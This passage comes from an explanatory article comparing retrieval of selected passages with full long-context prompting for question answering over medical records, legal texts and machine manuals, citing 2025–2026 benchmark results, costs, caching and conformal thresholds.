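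Akinrele and colleagues also checked whether the models cited the admissions that contained the evidence. Citation precision was 48.7% and recall 50.0% with retrieved passages, compared with 22.0% and 27.6% with the full record, and 13.5% and 11.1% with the latest admissions. The full record scored lower than retrieved passages mainly because the models often gave no usable citation. Only 44.9% of answers from the full record included one, compared with 87.5% from retrieved passages, and answers without one scored zero. Among answers that did include one, precision works out to about 49% for the full record and 56% for retrieved passages.

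### Does selection beat the full record?

The researchers conclude that selecting relevant evidence can work better than supplying more of the record. On average, models scored 63.1% with passages and facts and 44.8% with the full record, but most of that gap comes from Mistral. When given the full record, Mistral produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted the rest as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 61.8% and 57.4%.

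Qwen3's result is also a poor test of the full record because its context window, like Mistral's, held 32,000 tokens, and more than half of the timelines were longer. Only Llama and GLM-4, with windows of 128,000 tokens, could fit every timeline. For them, passages and facts beat the full record by 2.0 and 2.1 percentage points, or about 15 of the 714 answerable questions, which could easily be chance.

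In the experiment, these two models did about as well with 7,000 well-chosen tokens as with the whole record, which was five times as long. Which input worked better depended on the question. When GLM-4 had to explain a treatment decision from a single admission, it scored 88.1% with passages and facts and 81.8% with the full record. On questions about how a condition developed over several admissions, it scored 55.9% with the full record and 51.1% with passages and facts.

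The case for selection is stronger on unanswerable questions. GLM-4 handled 12.2% of them correctly with the full record and 30.8% with passages and facts, and Llama improved from 12.9% to 25.9%. This resembles the Minecraft test, in which models abstained less reliably when they received more text. But Mistral's 62.2% raises the average for retrieved facts to 33.5%, and the other three models averaged only 24%. Models may also have abstained correctly in some cases because their prompts contained so little information. GLM-4 did best on unanswerable questions when it was given the latest admissions, the method that gave its worst results on answerable ones.

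The scores are approximate. A second judging model's scores differed from the first's on about a fifth of the answers, and no clinician checked either set.

### Real notes and larger models

Myers and colleagues tested models on real notes from an American hospital, using 200 hospital stays for each of three tasks: listing the scans a patient had received, reconstructing the course of antibiotics for an infection, and naming the main diagnoses. The retriever found up to 60 passages of 128 tokens each, close to the 8,000 tokens of recent notes in the comparison. The table gives the results for o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Scans, drug names and diagnoses have F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The score for dates measures how far the answer overlapped with the correct periods. All scores are out of 100.

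| Task | Latest 8,000 tokens | 60 retrieved passages | Latest 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scans | 22.2 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Antibiotics, names | 67.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| Antibiotics, dates | 55.3 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| Main diagnoses | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

Patients have scans throughout a stay, so the last few notes mention only a fraction of them. Doctors probably repeat the main diagnoses in note after note, which would explain why recent notes were enough for that task. The harm from keeping only the latest notes therefore depends on whether doctors keep repeating the fact needed.

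The average stay in these tasks was between 74,000 and 108,000 tokens long, so 128,000 tokens usually covered all of it. Retrieval came close to the results from the full 128,000 tokens while using about a sixteenth as many. Neither method could find information that wasn't in the notes. For 22.4% of the antibiotics the researchers analyzed, the notes lacked some of the information needed, most often because treatment had begun at another hospital.

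A test with newer models and much longer records gave a similar result. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used real notes from 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes per patient. A model wrote the 508 questions, which a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, and physicians checked them. The main measure, fact recall, is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the tested model's answer.

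When the researchers filled the context window with the latest notes, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fact recall of 0.78 and GPT-5.4 had 0.72. Search by meaning did as well or better across the models and used 69% fewer tokens on average. For half of the questions, the oldest necessary fact was more than 38,000 tokens back, so a prompt with only the latest 7,000 or 8,000 tokens would have missed some of the evidence for most questions. In the most extreme case, it was 7.2 million tokens back, while most leading models have context windows of about one million tokens.

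For 63 questions, the evidence went back more than 180,000 tokens in the record. Recall on these questions was 0.16 lower than on the others when the latest notes filled the window, and 0.25 lower when the researchers capped the notes at 180,000 tokens. With search, recall on them was not significantly lower.

Models also overlooked facts that were in the prompt. One patient with a cough and shortness of breath had a 2019 lung test showing severely obstructed airflow. Claude Opus 4.7 reported the test when a search had selected it for the prompt, but missed it when it appeared among the recent notes. Cahoon and colleagues blame duplicated text and unclear dates.

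In a sample of 50 answers, 99.2% of the facts the models stated matched the record. A doctor who checked every sentence would find very few errors, but wouldn't learn what the answer had left out. Some omissions aren't mistakes, because doctors can read the same question differently. When the researchers also accepted other valid readings and counted whichever gave the best score, recall rose by 0.12.

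### Questions about change over time

Retrieval is less dependable when the answer depends on how a patient's condition changed. The best-matching passages may describe two points in a long illness and omit what happened between them. In the Stanford test, questions that combined several encounters had lower recall with every method. Recall fell by 0.13 with search by meaning and by 0.12 with the latest notes, so search didn't solve this problem.

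AlMannaa and colleagues combined keyword search, search by meaning and a reranker, and found that this generally beat giving the model all the notes. The largest model they tested this way was Qwen2.5 32B. On questions about several notes, it scored 62.5 for correctness with all the notes, 73.5 with 15 retrieved passages and 60.4 with five.

They then sorted the questions by type. On 47 questions about topics such as discharge instructions or a patient's condition, retrieval did better in 62% of cases and the full record in 28%. On 41 questions about the order of events or changes between visits, the full record did better in 54% and retrieval in 37%. The second difference is only seven questions, but it agrees with GLM-4's results on the artificial timelines.

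Summarizing the record in advance looks riskier than retrieving passages or supplying the full text. In one task of *ClinTraceBench* (2026), a test using dialogues derived from patient records, Claude Sonnet scored 0.86 with retrieved passages, 0.83 with the full text and 0.63 with a summary. In the earlier experiment, extracted facts also led to worse results than the original passages on answerable questions, presumably because the extraction had dropped details.

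Another approach is to make dates part of the ranking. Cao, Chen and Guo (2026), in *EHR-RAG*, worked with structured records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results as dated entries. Their system scores each passage of text by its similarity to the query and its place in time:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × time score

The time score is high for events near the beginning of the record or near the present and low for those in between, on the idea that the start of an illness and its latest stage tend to matter most. The system also tracks each laboratory value separately, searches in several rounds, and looks for evidence both for and against an outcome.

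The researchers used GPT-5 to predict four outcomes. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible outcomes.

| Prediction | Latest events | Ordinary retrieval | EHR-RAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long hospital stay | 66.5 | 64.8 | 70.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 44.4 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
| Heart attack | 58.0 | 59.8 | 76.3 |
| Severity of anemia | 28.4 | 20.4 | 44.1 |

Ordinary retrieval did worse than using the latest events on three of the four tasks. For predicting readmission and anemia, it also did worse than sampling events evenly across the record. Retrieval by similarity alone can evidently miss the recent events that a prediction needs. The paper's results for two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, can't be used to confirm this because their columns are identical, probably by mistake.

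Favoring both ends of a record can also hide events in the middle. Suppose α is 0.5 and the woman's bleed has a similarity of 0.8 but a time score of only 0.02, because it happened four years ago in a record that goes back ten. Its total is 0.41. A routine note from last month with a similarity of 0.5 and a time score of 0.9 totals 0.70, so it ranks above the bleed.

### Searching the record in several rounds

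A doctor reading a chart often learns from one note what to look for in the next. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models benefit from working this way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,800 questions about what would happen next to hospital patients, such as which drug they would receive. The scores are F1 out of 100.

| What the model could use | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
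|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 100 events from the past 24 hours | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| Full record, up to 100,000 tokens | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| One round of searches | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Several rounds of searches | 63.9 | 59.3 |

In one case, the first round of searches turned up a blood thinner the patient had taken and an order for a CT scan. The model then requested the scan report, found a large bleed in the brain and correctly predicted a drug to reverse the blood thinner. When limited to one round, the model had to choose all its searches in advance. It never retrieved the report and predicted a blood thinner, which the bleed made dangerous.

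Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to searching in rounds rather than to having more of the record. That fits Claude's results better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did slightly better with the full record. But the "full" record lost its oldest entries whenever it exceeded 100,000 tokens, so for longer records it was another way of keeping recent notes. On records above 250,000 tokens, searching in several rounds beat this shortened record by 2.1 points for Claude and 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

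More rounds of searching don't necessarily help. In the Stanford test, Claude Opus 4.7's recall was 0.08 lower with a system that searched repeatedly, but only by keyword, than with the latest notes.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with specialists' reading of the records. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors often treat for years with one therapy after another. Oncologists in Munich agreed on answers to 469 questions about 100 patients, and the open model gpt-oss-120b then answered the same questions. It matched the oncologists on 71.5% with a single search, 75.4% with repeated searches and 75.8% when given as much of the record as fit in its context window.

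A more elaborate system scored 79.6%. It planned its searches, could filter by date, and followed written instructions for each type of question. Removing the instructions lowered the score by three percentage points, while removing any other single component lowered it by at most 0.4. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from telling the model how specialists approach such questions. For the ten patients with the longest records, the system scored 75.3%, compared with 61.8% for the filled context window, but ten patients are too few to establish the size of that gap.

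The system's errors were about as common as disagreements among the oncologists, but a senior specialist judged 58% of the errors clinically significant, compared with 19% of the disagreements. In a sample of the system's answers, the cited documents fully supported at least half of those that differed from the oncologists' answers. When the cited documents gave an answer no support, it was usually because the search had missed a relevant document.

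## Do million-token windows remove the need to choose?

On patient records, models often scored about the same with retrieved passages as with the full text. Long-context prompting, which places whole documents or a whole collection in the context window instead of retrieved passages, should help more with documents that depend on exact wording and refer to one another, such as statutes and contracts.

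### What whole documents preserve

In the invented tenancy statute, the search found section 8 on returning deposits but missed section 12, which makes an exception for abandoned tenancies. A model that receives the entire statute has both sections, along with the definition in section 2. Section 12 is included even though it shares no key words with the question, because no search ranks the sections. The statute's title and date also stay with its clauses.

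Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, saw both advantages in tests on news articles and research papers. Similarity search was far more likely to find at least one of the passages needed to answer a question than to find all of them. Splitting documents also removed identifying details, which were needed when a question named a paper only by its first author or a few words of its title.

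Some questions don't resemble the passages that answer them. *Legal AI Benchmarking* (Hron, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a defendant contradicted himself in his testimony. A search would probably return only passages that discuss contradictions, but the answer requires comparing the defendant's statements with one another. A transcript with 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs to compare.

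### Where retrieval has the advantage

Retrieval also works on collections far too large for any window, such as case law and PubMed. *UNREAL* (2026) describes a test with inputs of up to 100 million tokens, drawn from about 21 million Wikipedia passages.

Retrieved passages are also easier to check. A lawyer can read five of them in a few minutes and see everything the model received. When the prompt contains hundreds of pages, the lawyer depends on the model to point to the right ones. Banerjee and colleagues therefore numbered the lines of the input and had models cite the lines they used. This makes a long prompt much easier to check, but the models left out some of the evidence when an answer depended on two separate facts. Their citations also got much worse when the text contradicted what they had learned in training, as it would for a model that learned the six-year limitation period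 and then receives the four-year amendment.

These tests don't settle which approach is better overall. For the news questions, the researchers had done most of the selecting for long-context prompting. The long prompts always contained the articles with the answer and only 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609.

### Three manuals or a few passages

The safety-manual comparison by Hamilton and colleagues is fairer because both approaches drew on the same three manuals, which covered a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm designed to work alongside people. The two models each answered the 162 questions once with each of the three kinds of input in the table, and a larger model, GPT-5 Pro, graded the 972 answers.

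| What the model received | Correct, GPT-5.4 mini | Correct, GPT-5.4 nano | Average input in tokens | Average cost per question | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three manuals | 75.9% | 70.4% | 247,754 | 11.8 cents | 2.8 seconds |
| Passages found by meaning | 67.3% | 63.6% | 8,399 | 0.45 cents | 4.0 seconds |
| Passages found by keyword | 62.3% | 59.3% | 8,569 | 0.46 cents | 3.6 seconds |

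Overall, 73.1% of answers were correct with the full manuals, compared with 65.4% with passages retrieved by meaning. Among the 324 pairs of answers, only the answer from the full manuals was correct in 52, and only the answer from the retrieved passages was correct in 27. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but the test treated the two models' answers to the same question as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if they were.

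The 27 pairs show that a model can have the full text and still miss something it would have found in a short selection. With all the manuals, the models got 87 of the 324 answers wrong, and retrieval would have corrected almost a third of them. Neither approach worked in the other 60 cases, but some of those weren't real errors, because GPT-5 Pro also marked answers wrong when a model correctly reported that the manuals didn't contain the information. Machine manuals convey a lot through diagrams and warning icons, which text extraction loses.

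Long-context prompting wasn't slower, even though the models processed almost 30 times as many tokens. Its median time was the shortest of the three, but the differences in average time weren't statistically significant. This may be because searching also takes time and these prompts were only a quarter of a million tokens long. The researchers also mention caching as a possible reason.

### What one question costs

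GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens, so the input for one question cost:

All manuals: 247,754 × $0.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.1858

Passages found by meaning: 8,399 × $0.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0063

Output tokens were more expensive, at $4.50 per million, but the answers were so short that they added less than a tenth of a cent. The totals were $0.1864 with the manuals and $0.0070 with the passages. The manuals contained 29.5 times as many tokens as the passages but cost only about 26 times as much to use, because the answers cost about the same in both cases.

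Whether this is expensive depends on the value of a correct answer. With GPT-5.4 mini, the manuals added 17.9 cents to the cost of each question and 8.6 percentage points to accuracy, or about $2.07 for each additional correct answer. With GPT-5.4 nano, each additional correct answer cost about 70 cents. A small manufacturer with thousands of routine questions might object to paying that, but a hospital would readily pay it for a question about a dose.

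The researchers' cost figures match the full price for every token, although every prompt contained the same manuals in the same order. These conditions are ideal for caching, because a provider can reuse stored work only if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. The developer has to put the documents first and the question last, because a change near the beginning makes the work stored for all later text unusable. Caching helps retrieval much less, because the retrieved passages change with the question.

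Suppose that storing the manuals in a cache costs 25% more than ordinary input and that each later use costs a tenth of the normal price. A single question to GPT-5.4 mini would cost 23 cents, more than without caching. Over ten questions asked before the cache expires, the average would be about four cents. Over a hundred, it would be about two cents, which is three times the cost of retrieval, compared with 26 times without caching. But caching doesn't help the model find the right line among 247,754 tokens.

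General price cuts, by contrast, leave the ratio between the two approaches' costs unchanged. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and charges $8 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes both approaches a fifth cheaper.

### Questions that need every document

Retrieval does much worse when the answer depends on the whole collection. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,316 questions about company finances, universities and real estate. One type asks which companies had higher basic than diluted earnings per share, so answering it requires figures from every company's report. The researchers had several models extract the figures into a table, then computed the reference answers from it with database queries.

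Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions with the whole collection in the prompt, with retrieved passages, and as a "memory agent" that read the collection piece by piece while updating notes of limited length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Collection size in tokens, up to | Whole collection | Retrieved passages | Memory agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 128,000 | 80.2 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
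| 1 million | 50.7 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
| 4 million | didn't fit | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| 10 million | didn't fit | 1.2 | 11.1 |

Putting the whole collection in the context window gave the best results wherever it fit. Retrieval was unsuited to these questions, which required every figure in the collection. For some of the larger collections, the system retrieved fewer passages than there were documents, so it could not retrieve every figure.

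The task grew along with the prompt, so the drop from 80.2% to 50.7% doesn't by itself show that the model read the longer prompt badly. Every document was at least 10,240 tokens long, so the smaller collections held at most about nine documents on average, and the larger ones up to 88. A model that read each document correctly 98% of the time, however long the prompt, would get all nine right in 83% of cases but all 88 in only 17%. A human expert also did worse on the larger collections, answering nine of 12 questions correctly at the smaller size and six of 12 at the larger one, with 90 minutes for each.

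A law firm faces the same kind of task if it wants to know how many of its 80 leases allow the tenant to leave early. It could run the model on each lease separately and count the results with ordinary software. This uses about as many input tokens as putting all 80 leases in one prompt, and someone can check the result for each lease.

### Scores from 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at finding information in long inputs. A common test near a million tokens is MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and one million tokens. In the same range, OpenAI reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6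 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. At least on this test, the best models have therefore nearly solved the problem of finding a passage in a nearly full window.

Combining information is harder than finding it. In GraphWalks, a model is given a long list of connections in a network and must identify, for example, which points can be reached from a starting point in a certain number of steps. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own results from June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. These scores can't be compared directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's much lower scores on *CorpusQA* because the tasks are too different.

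Lawyers and doctors also have to track facts that change, such as which medication a patient is taking after years of changed prescriptions. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with a similar structure, such as following balls under cups through a long series of swaps. With 512,000 tokens of input, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made few mistakes when they only had to recall a fact, but on three of the six tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies.

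This probably understates what the models can do in practice. The researchers set their reasoning effort to medium and told them not to rely on code, which would have made the cups easy to follow. A patient's prescriptions also change far less often than the cups do. But the result is a good reason not to infer from a high MRCR score that a model can work out the current state of the law from a long series of amendments.

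### When the record fits and the answer is still incomplete

Models can leave things out even when the input fills only a small part of the window. In November 2026, the open model Kimi K3 had the top score, 88.7%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of documents. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 43.9%, on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses medical records.

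Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes the company's own test, in which the medical records are only about 25,000 to 64,000 tokens long. An answer passes only if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. The best models rarely made false statements. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, but no model gave complete answers more than 64.8% of the time.

The test is deliberately hard. It has 60 private questions about ten artificial cases, and a complete answer must include every reasoning step in the reference answer. For one question, the model has to work out from four neurosurgical consultations why surgery became less and less of an option. The 43.9% pass rate therefore shows that a model can still give incomplete answers with the entire record in its prompt, but not that it would mislead a doctor more than half the time.

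Input length doesn't seem to be the main cause. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* reports that in an earlier version of the test, mixing unrelated medical and insurance forms into the records had only a small effect on most models. But those forms belonged to other people and were probably easy to ignore. Old notes about the same patient would be more confusing.

### How one legal publisher decided

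In April 2025, Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, described how the company chose between the two approaches for its legal assistant, CoCounsel. In the company's own tests, entering the full text generally beat retrieval for most of CoCounsel's document tasks. The company kept retrieval for tasks that require searching a repository, such as all case law. Hron also considers retrieval effective for simple facts that are easy to find in a document, such as a name.

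The company didn't rely on the full window, though, because most models could find one or a few details in several hundred thousand tokens but missed more when a task required tracking many. For complex tasks, CoCounsel still split long documents, even if the documents would have fit. Splitting differs from retrieval if the model then reads every piece, because no piece is left out based on its ranking.

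Hron gives no scores, so nobody outside the company can check how large the differences were, and the models have changed since. Later research supports his point about difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The models often did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that developers should treat the advertised window only as an input limit and test separately how far the model can retrieve and reason.

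### Letting the model look things up

A middle course is to let the model open parts of a long document as it needs them. *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can search for exact words, skim the text and read selected parts closely. It keeps a short list of findings, each with its location in the document, and repeatedly checks what is still missing. The final answer draws only on this list, so a reader can trace each finding to its source.

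The researchers compared their selective-reading system with long-context prompting on LooGLE-v2, a set of questions about long texts on law, finance, games and computer code. Their system answered 78.7% correctly and used about 29,700 tokens per question, including all its intermediate steps. Gemini 3 Pro, with the text in its prompt, answered 68.5% correctly and used about 273,900 tokens per question. On the legal questions alone, the selective-reading system was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, scoring 86.7% against 87.5%.

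The system takes longer per question than a single long prompt, and it starts over for each new question about the same document. It suits questions whose answer lies in a small part of the text. Finding contradictions in a transcript would require reading most of it, which would eliminate most of the savings.

### Four collections

How much selection is still needed depends mostly on the size of the collection. The table assumes 400 tokens per page and GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, including the doubled rate for long requests.

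| Collection | Assumed size | Does all of it fit? | Input cost per question, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | 60 pages, or 24,000 tokens | Yes | 19 cents |
| A case file | 2,000 pages, or 800,000 tokens | Yes, but only just | $12.80 |
| A hospital's guidelines | 150 guidelines of 50 pages, or 3 million tokens | No | $1.60 for ten whole guidelines |
| A national body of case law | 1 million decisions of ten pages, or 4 billion tokens | No | 96 cents for 30 whole decisions |

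For a single contract, there is little reason to retrieve passages, because nineteen cents is trivial next to the cost of a missed exception. Someone still has to check that the prompt contains the right documents, since a contract may depend on standard terms in another file or on an amendment signed years later.

A case file of 2,000 pages nearly fills the window, and one of 10,000 pages doesn't fit. Ten questions about the smaller file would cost $128 at full price. With caching at the rates given earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, they would cost about $22 if the lawyer asked them all within half an hour. That may be worth paying to find contradictions or work out the order of events, but a search is enough to find the date of one letter. The file also contains few of the statutes and precedents that apply to the case, so the lawyer still has to search for those separately.

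The hospital can't load all its guidelines, but it could load the ten that one department uses most. Every doctor in the department would then query the same text, which makes caching worthwhile during busy hours. Loading a whole document would keep the usual dose of apixaban together with the conditions for halving it. The remaining task is to choose the right guidelines in their current versions. For a patient with both atrial fibrillation and kidney disease, the right ones may come from two departments. The prompt also needs room for the patient's record.

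Retrieval still has to do nearly all the selecting from national case law, because running a model over a million decisions would cost at least $32,000 per question. But with a large window, the system can use passages to identify relevant decisions and then load the best 30 in full. In the example of the penalty for a missing list, the passage from *Ortiz* ranked 23rd, so this method would have put the entire opinion in the prompt, including the court's reasons for rejecting *Hale*. If no passage from *Ortiz* had ranked high enough, the model would have received the full text of *Hale* and the decisions that followed it, and the lawyer would have had even more text supporting the wrong rule.

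## What makes the selection safer?

Several remedies are meant to get a source like *Ortiz* into the prompt without sending the model everything else. They act at different steps of the search, and each leaves some errors for a person to catch.

### Searching widely, then reranking

The simplest remedy is to fetch many candidates, often a hundred, and use a reranker to pick the few the model receives. In tests by Tian and colleagues on Natural Questions, reranking the top 100 keyword results raised the average F1 score of Llama 3 8B's answers from 0.33 to 0.40, with two passages in the prompt. Search by meaning reached 0.48 without a reranker, so a better retriever helped about twice as much as reranking a weaker one's results.

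Adding steps to the selection process doesn't always help. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues, 2025) reports on searches of about 59,000 Chinese online consultations about cancer. Reranking alone gave the best balance of accuracy and delay, while merging rankings before reranking added noise and no benefit. The study's automatic scores measured how closely an answer resembled the doctor's original reply, which is only loosely related to whether the advice was safe.

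A reranker can only choose from the passages that the retriever fetches. *Ortiz* ranked 23rd, so a reranker given 20 candidates wouldn't receive it. Fetching 100 candidates would include it, but the reranker might still rank it low for the same reason that the retriever did.

### Letting k vary with the question

Another remedy is to replace the fixed k with a cutoff that depends on the scores. Suppose the six best passages for the question about suing over a deposit have similarities of 0.86, 0.84, 0.83, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. The largest drop comes after the third passage, so the software keeps only the first three. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, use this rule but also keep the next five passages as a margin. The amendment, in sixth place, would reach the model only because of the margin.

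The rule was tested on questions that require collecting facts from many places in 100,000 tokens of text. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages that each method found, grouped by how much of the text was relevant.

| Method | 5,000 tokens relevant | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed budget of 5,000 tokens | 51.9 | 31.8 | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| Fixed budget of 25,000 tokens | 78.5 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 39.6 |
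| Cut at the largest gap | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 67.4 |

The fixed budget of 25,000 tokens retrieved more of the relevant passages than the gap rule in three of the four columns. The gap rule's results stayed fairly steady when the amount of relevant text changed, which is an advantage because a developer usually can't predict that amount. It still missed about three in ten relevant passages. On images of document pages, *ViSAR* (2026) found that cutting at the largest gap didn't reliably preserve accuracy.

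A system could also predict the quality of its answer and retrieve more passages when the predicted quality is low. Tian and colleagues tested predictors based on the search results, such as the top passage's score and how closely the passages resemble one another. With two passages in the prompt, the best single predictor had a correlation of 0.30 with answer quality and 0.20 with the benefit of retrieval, where 1 would be perfect. Combining predictors worked better, but the researchers didn't test whether choosing the number of passages this way improves answers.

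### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cutoff from past questions, so that the system keeps the needed passage in a chosen share of cases. Suppose a law firm chooses 90%. The developer collects 99 questions that its lawyers have asked, called the calibration set, and someone marks the passage that each one needs. For each question, the software computes the distance to that passage, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It then sorts the 99 distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at this position:

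position = (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

If the 90th distance is 0.38, the system gives the model every passage with a similarity of at least 0.62. That could be three passages for one question and 40 for another.

The guarantee comes from ranking the distances. If a new question is of the same kind as the 99, the distance to its needed passage is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places before, between and after the 99 sorted distances. It is within the threshold in 90 of those places. The guarantee holds even for a poor retriever, but the threshold would then be looser and let in many more irrelevant passages.

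Now suppose the firm opens the assistant to its clients, who write "my landlord kept my money" where a lawyer would write "unreturned deposit". If this lowers every needed passage's similarity by 0.08, only passages that would have scored at least 0.70 for a lawyer's question still pass. If 75 of the 99 calibration passages scored that high, the system keeps the needed passage about 76% of the time. Users couldn't see this change on the screen. The developer has to mark a new set of clients' questions and compute a new threshold.

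*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a fixed k on news articles. Keeping the top 30 snippets for each question removed 30% of the text but retained only 76% of the relevant snippets. A conformal threshold set to retain 90% of them met its target and removed 35% of the text. It did better on both measures because it kept many snippets for some questions and few for others. Answer quality barely changed, rising from 0.69 without filtering to 0.70. A language model labeled the snippets for relevance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its labels by hand, so the guarantee applies to relevance as that model labels it.

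When an answer needs several passages, it matters whether the guarantee covers one of them or all of them. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested thresholds on claims paired with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. With a 90% target for keeping at least one supporting passage, the system kept at least one for 92.1% of claims but kept every supporting passage for only 45.7%. Calibrating on the hardest passage to find for each claim raised the share with every passage kept to 91.6%, but the average set grew from 3.3 passages to 8.3. A question about abandoned tenancies needs the guarantee that covers all passages, since keeping section 8 without section 12 produces the wrong date.

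Their results also show that a threshold can miss its target when the questions change. One calibrated on another collection of claims, FEVER, kept a supporting passage for only 77.9% of the original claims, against a target of 90%. Even when both calibration and test claims came from FEVER, the figure was 83.3%, apparently because claims about different Wikipedia pages varied in difficulty. A firm that calibrates on tenancy questions and then adds tax law could have the same problem.

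The 90% target is also an average. If 80 of 100 questions are simple and the system keeps the needed passage for 78 of them, it can still meet the target while missing the passage for eight of the other 20, which may be the questions with exceptions.

Finally, a threshold can only filter what the search has found. In a small live test by Jenkins and Cardei, the retrieved passages contained no evidence for or against 142 claims, and the system did not abstain on any of them.

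The same mathematics can be used to filter the finished answer by deleting claims that score too low. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict settings often left an empty answer, which counts as free of errors but is useless. They also found that the guarantee against errors failed with distractors or changed questions.

### Summarizing sources to fit

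More sources fit in the same space if they are summarized. Thirty decisions of 4,000 tokens each take up 120,000 tokens, but 400-token summaries of them take up 12,000. A summary can also make a decision easier to find. If the summary of *Ortiz* has one field for the legal question and another for overruled decisions, it will contain "deposit", "itemized list" and "*Hale*", which don't appear together in the original passage.

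*Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Google's Gemini Pro filled in a template for each judgment, and the system turned the facts of a new case into legal questions before searching. The researchers tested it with only 15 queries on 50 judgments, about 35 of which were relevant to at least one query. On average, it found 67% of the relevant judgments. Its mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant results near the top, was 0.36. This isn't comparable with the earlier best of 0.16, because finding the right judgment among 50 is much easier than finding it among the about 2,800 in the full collection.

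It is safer to search the summaries and then give the model the original text of the best matches. A summary written in advance can't anticipate every question, and Zhang and colleagues point out that any detail it omits is lost to all later reasoning. The summary of *Ortiz*, for example, might leave out what counts as bad faith, which is what the tenant's lawyer has to prove. In the tests described earlier, summaries of patient records did worse than original passages.

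### Filtering by date, place and validity

A filter selects documents by recorded facts, such as date, court or country, instead of by their wording. It could keep a Texas decision out of the results for an Ohio tenancy question, or exclude the 2016 advice on aspirin once the 2022 version is in the collection.

Filters can also remove too much or too little. If the software keeps only the current version of each statute, a lawyer with a dispute from 2019 gets the wrong law. If it removes *Hale* because a citator marks it as overruled, the 2014 and 2017 decisions that applied *Hale* may remain, and the model could still answer that the landlord owes $3,000. A better design would follow the citator's link from *Hale* to *Ortiz* and put *Ortiz* in the prompt, however low it ranks. This works only if someone has recorded the link.

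de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, specifies a system along these lines. It uses search by meaning only to identify the provision that a question concerns. Fixed operations then fetch the version in force on a given date, the article and chapter around it, and the act that produced it. The system logs every operation, so a lawyer can check which version it used. If the model picks the wrong provision or date at the start, however, the later steps will reliably return the wrong law. The paper describes a design and doesn't test it.

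Some experimental evidence supports training a model to respect dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) presents a small legal search agent that can consult a statute database and the web. It averaged 55.9 points on seven tasks, against 39.2 for the best general research agent and 50.6 for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. But its largest lead over DeepSeek, 96.7 to 63.3, was in reproducing the text of statutes, where the database helps a great deal, so it is unclear from the averages how much the attention to dates contributed.

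### Searching in rounds

Iterative retrieval replaces a fixed number of passages (k) with a search budget and a stopping rule. A developer might allow six searches of ten 500-token passages each, or at most 30,000 tokens. After each search, the model decides whether to search again or answer.

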